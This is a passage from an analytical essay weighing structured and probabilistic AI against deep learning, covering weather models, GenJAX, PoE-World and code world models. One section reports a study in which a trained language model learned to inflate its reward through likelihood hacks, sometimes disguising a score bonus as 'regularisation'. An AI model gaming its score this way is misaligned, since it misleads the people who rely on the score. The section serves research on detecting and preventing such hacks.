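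*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim about extrapolation more directly, on records broken by larger and larger margins. The AI ensembles' lead grew with the margin for heat, but for wind it shrank as the margin and the forecasting range increased. The paper also found that scoring the forecasts against a different reconstruction of the actual weather can reverse the rankings, so small leads in either direction are weak evidence.

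Record heat is therefore no longer good evidence for structured models, and the case for them is stronger on extreme wind. But the AI systems still depend on physics programs. Their training data comes from a program that fills the gaps between past observations, and most of them start each forecast from another program's estimate of the current weather. Researchers have begun to build AI systems that work directly from observations. If these perform as well as the current systems, AI forecasting will depend less on physics programs.

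### Which knowledge to build in

Shimon Whiteson, a reinforcement learning researcher at Oxford, replied to Sutton on Twitter within days of the 2019 essay, arguing that Sutton had misread the history. Whiteson said that researchers tried many ways of building knowledge into AI and discarded nearly all of them, as happens in any science, but that the few that survived, such as convolution, are essential to modern systems. He also disputed Sutton's argument about complexity, saying that a world too complex for people to describe is also too hard to search or learn about without good assumptions. On this view, researchers have to build in some knowledge and must decide which.

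The "no free lunch" theorem seems to support Whiteson. Under the theorem, all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so an algorithm can do better on some problems only by doing worse on others. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* concludes that better performance requires assumptions about the kind of problem at hand. That is true, but the assumptions can be very broad. Most of the possible problems in the theorem are pure noise, which nobody wants to predict. Transformers do well on text, photographs, molecules and tables, so their built-in assumptions must fit a large share of the problems people care about.

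Sutton would probably accept that some built-in knowledge is unavoidable. The two disagree about how much we can learn from the built-in knowledge that has lasted. The knowledge that has lasted longest tends to be exactly or almost exactly true and to apply throughout a field, so people need to state it only once. Convolution and rotational symmetry fit this description. A list of the features of a good chess position doesn't, because every item has exceptions.

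Physicist Kyle Cranmer applied a version of Whiteson's argument to science in 2025. The argument is strongest there, because centuries of experiments have established laws with very small errors, which keeps b low. A network that must conserve energy loses nothing if energy really is conserved. Even so, the results on molecules and proteins show that a network can sometimes learn such regularities from data with an acceptable amount of data and compute. A general-purpose structured AI would also have to work outside science, where exact laws are rare and the argument is much weaker.

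### Is history a fair sample?

Sutton drew the lesson from fields in which a general method had won. People tend to forget the general methods that failed, and someone summing up AI's history in 1980 could have drawn the opposite lesson. In 1958 Richard Friedberg of IBM tried to make a computer learn to program itself by making small random changes to its instructions and keeping those that helped. It did worse than picking programs at random. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon started in 1957, was meant to solve every kind of problem with a single search method. It solved logic puzzles, but larger problems had far too many possibilities to search. By the late 1970s, programs filled with expert knowledge of chemistry or medicine were doing much more useful work. Edward Feigenbaum, who led their development, concluded that a program's power comes mainly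 from the knowledge it contains.

Sutton could answer that these methods were early rather than wrong. Language models now write programs and improve them by trial and error, which is similar to what Friedberg attempted. But a general method that failed for 60 years was a poor choice for anyone who had to deliver a working system in that time.

Knowing how much the forgotten failures matter would require counting attempts as well as winners. Suppose researchers had tried 100 general methods and 100 structured ones, and five of the general methods and one of the structured ones had become the best in their fields. Most general methods would have failed, but the objection to structured AI would still hold, because a general method would have been five times as likely to succeed. If researchers had tried 500 general methods to get those five winners, both kinds would have had the same 1% chance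 of success, and general methods would have won more often only because researchers tried more of them. Nobody appears to have made such a count. In the past decade, far more money and talent have gone into neural networks than into structured models, so the recent successes of neural networks are weaker evidence for general methods than they seem.

The tasks may be unrepresentative too. Benchmarks tend to exist where somebody has already collected plenty of data, which is where general methods do best. In *The FIL Hypothesis*, Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026) point out that AI's successes have also commonly come on tasks where the system could find out almost at once whether an answer was right. AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million games, and a computer could score each one in under a second. If checking an answer takes an hour, as it can in chemistry, a million checks take 114 years.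 Rozanov and colleagues expect built-in knowledge to regain its value on such tasks. In their own test, a language model writing code for graphics processors did better when people divided the job into stages, such as getting the code to run before making it fast.

Slow checks aren't always a barrier, though. With 10,000 laboratories or computers working at once, a million one-hour checks take about four days. Rozanov and colleagues also list protein folding among the tasks with instant feedback, but that feedback exists only because biologists had spent decades measuring structures, often working for months on each one. Weather models similarly learn from an archive that lets them check forecasts immediately. General methods are at a disadvantage when checks are slow or expensive, cannot run in parallel, and nobody has stored the results of earlier ones, as when studying a drug's effects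 over 20 years. Such tasks rarely become benchmarks, so a list of past contests would mostly leave them out.

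## Two routes by which structured models might catch up

Two advantages that neural networks have over structured models may not last. Neural networks run on chips that suit them very well, and nobody has to write out the knowledge they contain. Some researchers are moving structured inference onto the same chips, and others are having language models write the structured models.

### Did neural networks win because of their hardware?

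In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the hardware and software of its day, and that people then take its success as proof that the idea was better. An idea that runs badly on current chips can likewise look like a bad idea. Neural networks are the main example. Researchers had worked out the essentials of training them by the 1980s, but large networks became practical only when graphics processors, developed for video games, turned out to be very fast at the multiplications involved.

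Structured inference has run badly on graphics processors, which are fast when thousands of calculations go through the same steps at the same time. Probabilistic programs take different branches depending on their random choices, and a Markov chain can't start its next step until it has finished the last one.

Hooker's argument is compatible with Sutton's advice to use methods that exploit whatever computation is getting cheaper, since a method that can't use that computation fails his test whatever its other merits. The argument matters more for its prediction that structured models should improve quickly once they can use modern chips, if hardware was the main obstacle. The history of speech recognition is a reason to doubt this. Hidden Markov models ran efficiently on ordinary processors for 25 years, and false assumptions seem to have limited them more than slow hardware did.

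### MIT's roadmap and GenJAX

MIT's Probabilistic Computing Project, whose members worked on the vision systems 3DP3 and GenMatter, wants to scale up probabilistic programming as others have scaled up neural networks. In its roadmap, ProbComp (2026) describes AI systems whose source code comes partly from engineers, partly from data and partly from descriptions in ordinary language. The group makes three claims about efficiency:

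- Programs in its languages need about a twentieth as many lines as expert handwritten code, and run at least as fast.
- Its experimental chips, which calculate at very low precision and have randomness built in, can be 100 to 10,000 times more power-efficient for this kind of work.
- It may therefore be possible to build AI that learns in real time from one or a few unlabelled examples, on "just tens of watts of power".

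The claim about chips would matter most if it held widely. If the cost of computation halves every two years, as assumed earlier, a hundredfold gain equals about 13 years of progress and a ten-thousandfold gain about 27. But efficiency only makes an existing capability cheaper. Shorter programs save experts time, but experts still have to know what to write.

*Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference* (Becker, Huot and colleagues, 2026) presents the group's language GenJAX, with detailed measurements. GenJAX runs probabilistic programs on graphics processors and is built on JAX, Google's software for calculating with large arrays of numbers. A user writes code that draws one possible world and scores it against the data, and an operation called vmap converts this into code that handles thousands of worlds in step. Where a program branches at random, GenJAX calculates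 both branches and keeps the one selected by the random choice. This wastes some work but lets all the calculations proceed together.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Estimate a coin's bias from 50 flips, using 2,000 guesses | 0.106 ms, against 0.105 ms for handwritten JAX code and 0.151 ms for NumPyro, an established probabilistic language |
| Work out the previous state of a Game of Life board with about a million cells | 2.8 seconds, with about 93% of cells correct |
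| Track a simulated robot from its distances to nearby walls | 2.4 ms |

The coin result shows that GenJAX's convenience barely slows it down. The second task was to infer the previous board in the Game of Life, where each cell lives or dies depending on its eight neighbours. Running a board forwards is easy, but working backwards is hard because a board with a million cells has 2 to the power of a million possible predecessors. Becker and colleagues divided the board into groups of cells that don't affect each other directly, and updated each group at once. They measured accuracy by running the inferred board forwards one step and comparing the result with the board they had started from.

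In two of Becker and colleagues' examples, choosing a better algorithm helped more than adding computation. To locate a robot, a standard method used 200 guesses about its position, while a custom method used five, each chosen by first checking a small grid of positions against the measurements. The custom method was more accurate and more than 20 times faster. The other example fitted a curve to data that included some wild errors. The standard method still gave poor answers with 100,000 guesses, close to the limit of the processor's memory, while a purpose-built combination of two other methods worked well. They present the freedom to customize inference as a strength of the language, and it is one, but it means that people still have to design the inference for each problem, as they did for NET-VISA and BPL.

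Extra guesses soon stop helping in large models. Suppose a guess is useful only if it gets every unknown quantity roughly right, and it has a 1 in 10 chance with each. With five unknowns, about one guess in 100,000 is useful, and with ten, one in 10 billion. A processor 100,000 times faster therefore allows only five more unknowns. Methods that update one unknown at a time can avoid this problem when each unknown depends directly on only a few others, as in the Game of Life, but they can get stuck when many unknowns are closely linked.

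### What a scaling curve would have to show

Even perfect inference would not let a structured model keep improving. A million runs of the burglar alarm program put the probability of a burglary at 18%, give or take about 0.3 percentage points. A hundred million runs reduce that uncertainty to 0.03 points, but they can't correct for the neighbour's cat, which the program leaves out. Like more data, faster inference can't reduce the error from a model's false assumptions. To improve as neural networks do, a structured system also has to use computation to revise the model itself, by finding new objects, causes and rules.

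Good evidence for the first route would therefore be a graph of performance on an open-ended task, such as answering questions about unfamiliar videos, against computation. Performance would have to keep rising as computation grew by several factors of ten, with the same human effort at every point. ProbComp's roadmap contains no such graph. Becker and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of guesses, and accuracy rises and then levels off. This is expected, because their example is a curve with three unknown numbers, and accuracy should stop improving once the program has found them. Loula Guimarães de Campos's models of very large tables show that structured models can take in a lot of data, which is necessary for this kind of scaling but not sufficient.

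Lack of money may be part of the reason. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes Unreasonable Labs, a start-up that combines language models with symbolic reasoning and raised $13.5 million in March 2026. World Labs, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, which are pursuing learned world models or reinforcement learning, each raised about a billion dollars or more. So even investors who doubt that language models are enough have mostly backed other kinds of learning. Unreasonable's main demonstration was a design for a strong, light, flexible sheet with a structure like a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer.

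### Language models as authors of structured models

The second route attacks the shortage of expert labour. It usually works like this:

1. A language model reads a description of a situation, some data, or both, and writes a program that could explain them.
2. A computer runs the program, either to infer hidden causes or to predict what happens next.
3. It scores the program by how many observations the program predicted correctly, or by the probability the program gave them.
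4. The language model sees the failures and writes a better version. Many systems keep several versions and spend most of their effort on the promising ones.

The 2026 survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* calls this approach increasingly prominent. The approach is attractive because people can inspect and test the finished program separately from the language model that wrote it.

*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) used the first two steps to imitate human reasoning. People read short stories about tug-of-war, canoe races or biathlons, then judged how strong each athlete was, how hard each had tried, and who would win the next match. For each story, the language model Llama 3.1 70B translated the observations and questions into code, listed relevant background knowledge, sketched which factors depend on which,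 and wrote a complete probabilistic program. Ordinary Bayesian inference then produced the answers.

In the hardest of three experiments, other volunteers had added details the designers hadn't planned for. One athlete took an energy drink, and another had pulled a shoulder muscle in an earlier match. The resulting programs multiplied their pulling strength by 1.3 and 0.7 respectively. A fixed program can't take account of unplanned details, but a system of this kind could write a new program that included the cat if the owner of the burglar alarm mentioned it.

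Wong and colleagues compared the system with the same language model on its own, answering either directly or after reasoning in words. The system's answers were generally closer to people's, especially in the experiment with the added details. In the biathlon stories, the methods did about equally well. The language model's own answers tended to change too much after a surprising result, sometimes describing a fast runner as slow after a single defeat. A probabilistic program can attribute the defeat partly to a lack of effort that day.

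The study measured agreement with people, so it doesn't show that the programs were more accurate. The language model was also modest by current standards, and Wong and colleagues note that stronger reasoning models would probably do better on their own and write better programs. The system also needed human help, since it could not handle remarks about earlier and later matches until the researchers gave it an example of how to represent the order of events.

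### Learning the rules of games

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model write hundreds of small programs for an Atari game instead of one large one. Each program states one regularity, such as "touching a skull kills the player" or "pressing left on a platform gives a speed of −2". The system combines their predictions by multiplication:

P(next state) ∝ P₁(next state)^θ₁ × P₂(next state)^θ₂ × …

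The system learns the weights θ from the data and deletes programs whose weights are very low. Suppose the only possible speeds are −2 and 0, and one program gives −2 a probability of 90% while another gives it 30%. If both weights are 1, the combined probability of −2 is 79%. If the first program has been more reliable and the weights are 2 and 0.5, it is 98%. Because the programs are separate and combined in this way, the language model can add or remove one without rewriting the rest.

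The system learned from a demonstration lasting less than a minute and at most 3,000 further steps of play. The researchers also tested it on altered versions of Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's when one side reaches 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 100 means the player has collected the first key.

| | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma |
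|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World with a planner | −12 | −14 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder, which writes one large program | −17 | −19 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing moves directly | −20 | −21 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, a standard learning algorithm, after 100,000 steps | −21 | −19 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO after 20 million steps | 17 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With little experience, PoE-World did best in all four games, although it still lost badly at Pong. PPO overtook it there only after more than a million steps, the same crossover seen throughout the record. PPO never collected the key in Montezuma's Revenge, but it is a weak baseline for that game because it rarely finds a reward by chance. By 2021 another learning method, Go-Explore, had far surpassed human scores in the game by systematically returning to promising places. PoE-World also didn't have to learn to identify objects, because it received a list of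 them from a detector, which the researchers had to repair by hand for each game.

Board and card games avoid the problem of vision. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and five recordings of random play. Gemini wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, works out the result of each, and recognises the end of the game. The researchers turned every recorded move into a test and sent failures back to Gemini to fix. A standard search algorithm then used the finished program to choose moves, simulating 1,000 games per move.

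This combination beat or matched Gemini choosing its own moves in nine of ten games, four of them invented for the study. In the five games without hidden information, it played about as well as the same search with the game's true code. For card games, Gemini also had to write a function to guess the hidden cards from what a player has seen. In gin rummy, the program still got between a fifth and a quarter of test positions wrong after 500 calls to Gemini. It was competitive only because Gemini, when choosing its own moves, often forfeited by failing to make a valid one.

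Lehrach and colleagues say that if the program is correct, more computation during play brings it closer to perfect play. The first route depends on this kind of scaling, but they tested only one amount of search. Also, only one side in their comparison used a search algorithm, so part of its advantage may come from search rather than from writing the rules as code.

### Passing every test and still losing

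A program can pass every test and still contain an important error. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) added a tiebreak rule to a small board game. The rule decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of games between competent ones. A program without the rule could match every recorded move and still win only 40% of games against an opponent with the true rules, compared with about 50% in an even match.

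The chance that N random games all fail to reveal such a rule is (1 − 0.025)^N, which is 88% for five games, 60% for 20 and 8% for 100. Recording games between good players would reveal it sooner. The GPT-5 models in the study correctly turned written rules into code, but none inferred the missing rule, even from examples chosen to show it. Stronger models may well do better, since GPT-6 Astra worked out the unstated rules of unfamiliar games and wrote its own symbolic models of them.

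Physical systems pose a similar difficulty. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) tested programs for a robot arm with two joints, whose angles fix the position of the fingertip. Every earlier method it tested, with three different language models, moved the fingertip as if it were floating freely. Appearance is harder still to write as code, so *Code World Model* (2026) uses code to track what happens in a scene and a learned video model to draw it, much as Infer3D combined a handwritten camera with a learned model of objects.

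### Programs that inflate their own score

A language model trained to write programs that fit data well may learn to cheat. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) report that this happened when they trained a small language model to write probabilistic programs that explain three coin flips. They rewarded the model with the logarithm of the probability that each program gave to the actual result.

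An honest program might treat the coin's bias as unknown, with every value equally likely. It would then give three heads a probability of 1/4, three tails 1/4, and each of the six mixed sequences 1/12. These add up to 1, as they must. The reward for three heads would be log(1/4), or −1.39. No honest program can get a reward above 0, because no probability is greater than 1.

Common probabilistic languages don't require a program's probabilities for all possible results to add up to 1. A program can read the flips and then set its prediction to match, which gives each of the eight sequences a probability of 1, for a total of 8. It can also add a bonus to its score. A bonus of 5 multiplies every probability by 148, so three heads gets a "probability" of 37. Karwowski and colleagues call a program whose total isn't 1 a likelihood hack.

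They trained the model twice, for just under 30 steps each time, with about 800 programs per step. Both runs produced such hacks by the fifth step. Some programs earned rewards from 7 up to the maximum of 20. By the end, 4.6% of the valid programs in one run and 3.6% in the other had used the function that adds a bonus, sometimes under an innocent name such as "regularisation". Untrained models used any such trick in less than 1% of programs. The prompt listed the function as permitted, though, and only 106 programs across both runs earned more than 0, so these short runs don't show whether most programs would eventually have cheated.

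The proposed fix is a restricted language with three rules. A program must score each data point exactly once and can't use it before then. It can't add anything else to its score. And it can't add two probability distributions together, which would double every probability. Under these rules, the probability of three flips always has the form

q(y₁) × q(y₂ | y₁) × q(y₃ | y₁, y₂)

where each factor is a proper probability distribution. Summing over the third flip gives 1, then summing over the second gives 1, and so does summing over the first. The total is therefore 1 for every program that the language allows, and a checker can enforce the rules without running the program.

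Karwowski and colleagues built one checker for PyMC, the language used in the experiment, and another for Stan, a popular statistical language. The PyMC checker rejected all 20 hacks they had collected, but it can't be complete because Python programs can alter themselves while running. Stan is easier to restrict. With minor changes or none, 62% of 1,163 existing Stan models fitted the Stan checker's rules, and the researchers expect improvements to raise this to about 80%.

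The checkers guarantee an honest score, but a valid program can still model the world incorrectly, for example by assuming that every coin is fair. The result still supports Russell's case for languages with exact meanings, because the proof covers every program in the language, including those no one has read.

### Does this answer Sutton or confirm him?

If language models become good at writing structured models, Sutton will have been right about how to build them, because their objects and rules will come from learning and search. The objection's second premise, that structured AI is the kind of approach that has historically lost, would then not apply. Russell could happily accept this outcome because he cares more about whether people can understand the finished system than about who wrote it.

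Most comparisons so far test whether a language model does better with a structured program than without one. The more important comparison is between a language model that must use a structured program and one that can choose when to write programs. In Rodionov's experiments on ARC-AGI-3, requiring a model written in Python sometimes lowered the score. A sufficiently capable system should do at least as well when it can choose whether to use a structured program as when it has to, so in the long run the reason to require one is likely to be safety rather than performance.

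The safety benefit depends on whether the language model stays in control after it writes the program. *Predictive Code Worlds* (2026) describes a robot system in which a small language model writes a control program for a few dollars, and the program then runs without the language model. People could in principle examine everything that will control the robot. If the language model instead stays in control and decides when to consult its programs, people can understand the programs but still can't predict what the system will do. *Predictive Code Worlds* also found that checks the system writes for itself are worth acting on only after the system has tested them against deliberate failures.

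Length is another limit, since PoE-World's models can run to more than 4,000 lines. An engineer can check any one rule, but working out what thousands of them do together is much harder. Misleading labels such as "regularisation" add to the difficulty, so people would need automatic checkers as well as readable code.

### Is equal capability necessary?

Defenders of structured AI can also reject the objection's third premise, that an alternative must match deep learning's capability to displace it. If a law required proof of safety for some task, a weaker system with such a proof could displace more capable systems without one for that task. Russell's proposed hardware, which would run only proven software, would have a similar effect.

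Liability could have a similar effect without banning anything. Suppose a neural network would earn a company $10 million a year more than a structured system, but has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage, compared with 0.1% for the structured system. The expected damage is $20 million a year for the network and $2 million for the structured system, so a company that had to pay in full would choose the structured system. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $200 million, its expected losses are only $2 million a year with the network and $0.2 million with the structured system, and it would choose the network. For the worst accidents, liability therefore works best if companies also have to carry insurance.

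The law's effect also depends on what evidence it requires. Medicines regulators approve drugs on the evidence of trials, even when nobody fully understands how a drug works, and a neural network could pass a similar test. Only a requirement for proof, or for an explanation that people can check, clearly favours structured systems, and a proof is only as good as its assumptions about the world. General models might also meet such a requirement by writing conventional software along with a proof that it is safe, in which case the winning product would come from the second route.

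Such a law would not close the capability gap elsewhere. Engineers can define a safe distance between trains precisely, then try to prove that a train will keep it. Nobody has a comparable definition of safety for giving advice, doing research or running a company, which are among the tasks where general models are most useful. Banning unproven systems from those tasks would mean doing without AI there, and companies or countries outside the law's reach would have a strong incentive to keep using them. Structured AI could therefore become securely established in railways or aviation while deep learning remained dominant in most other work, including the development of more capable AI.
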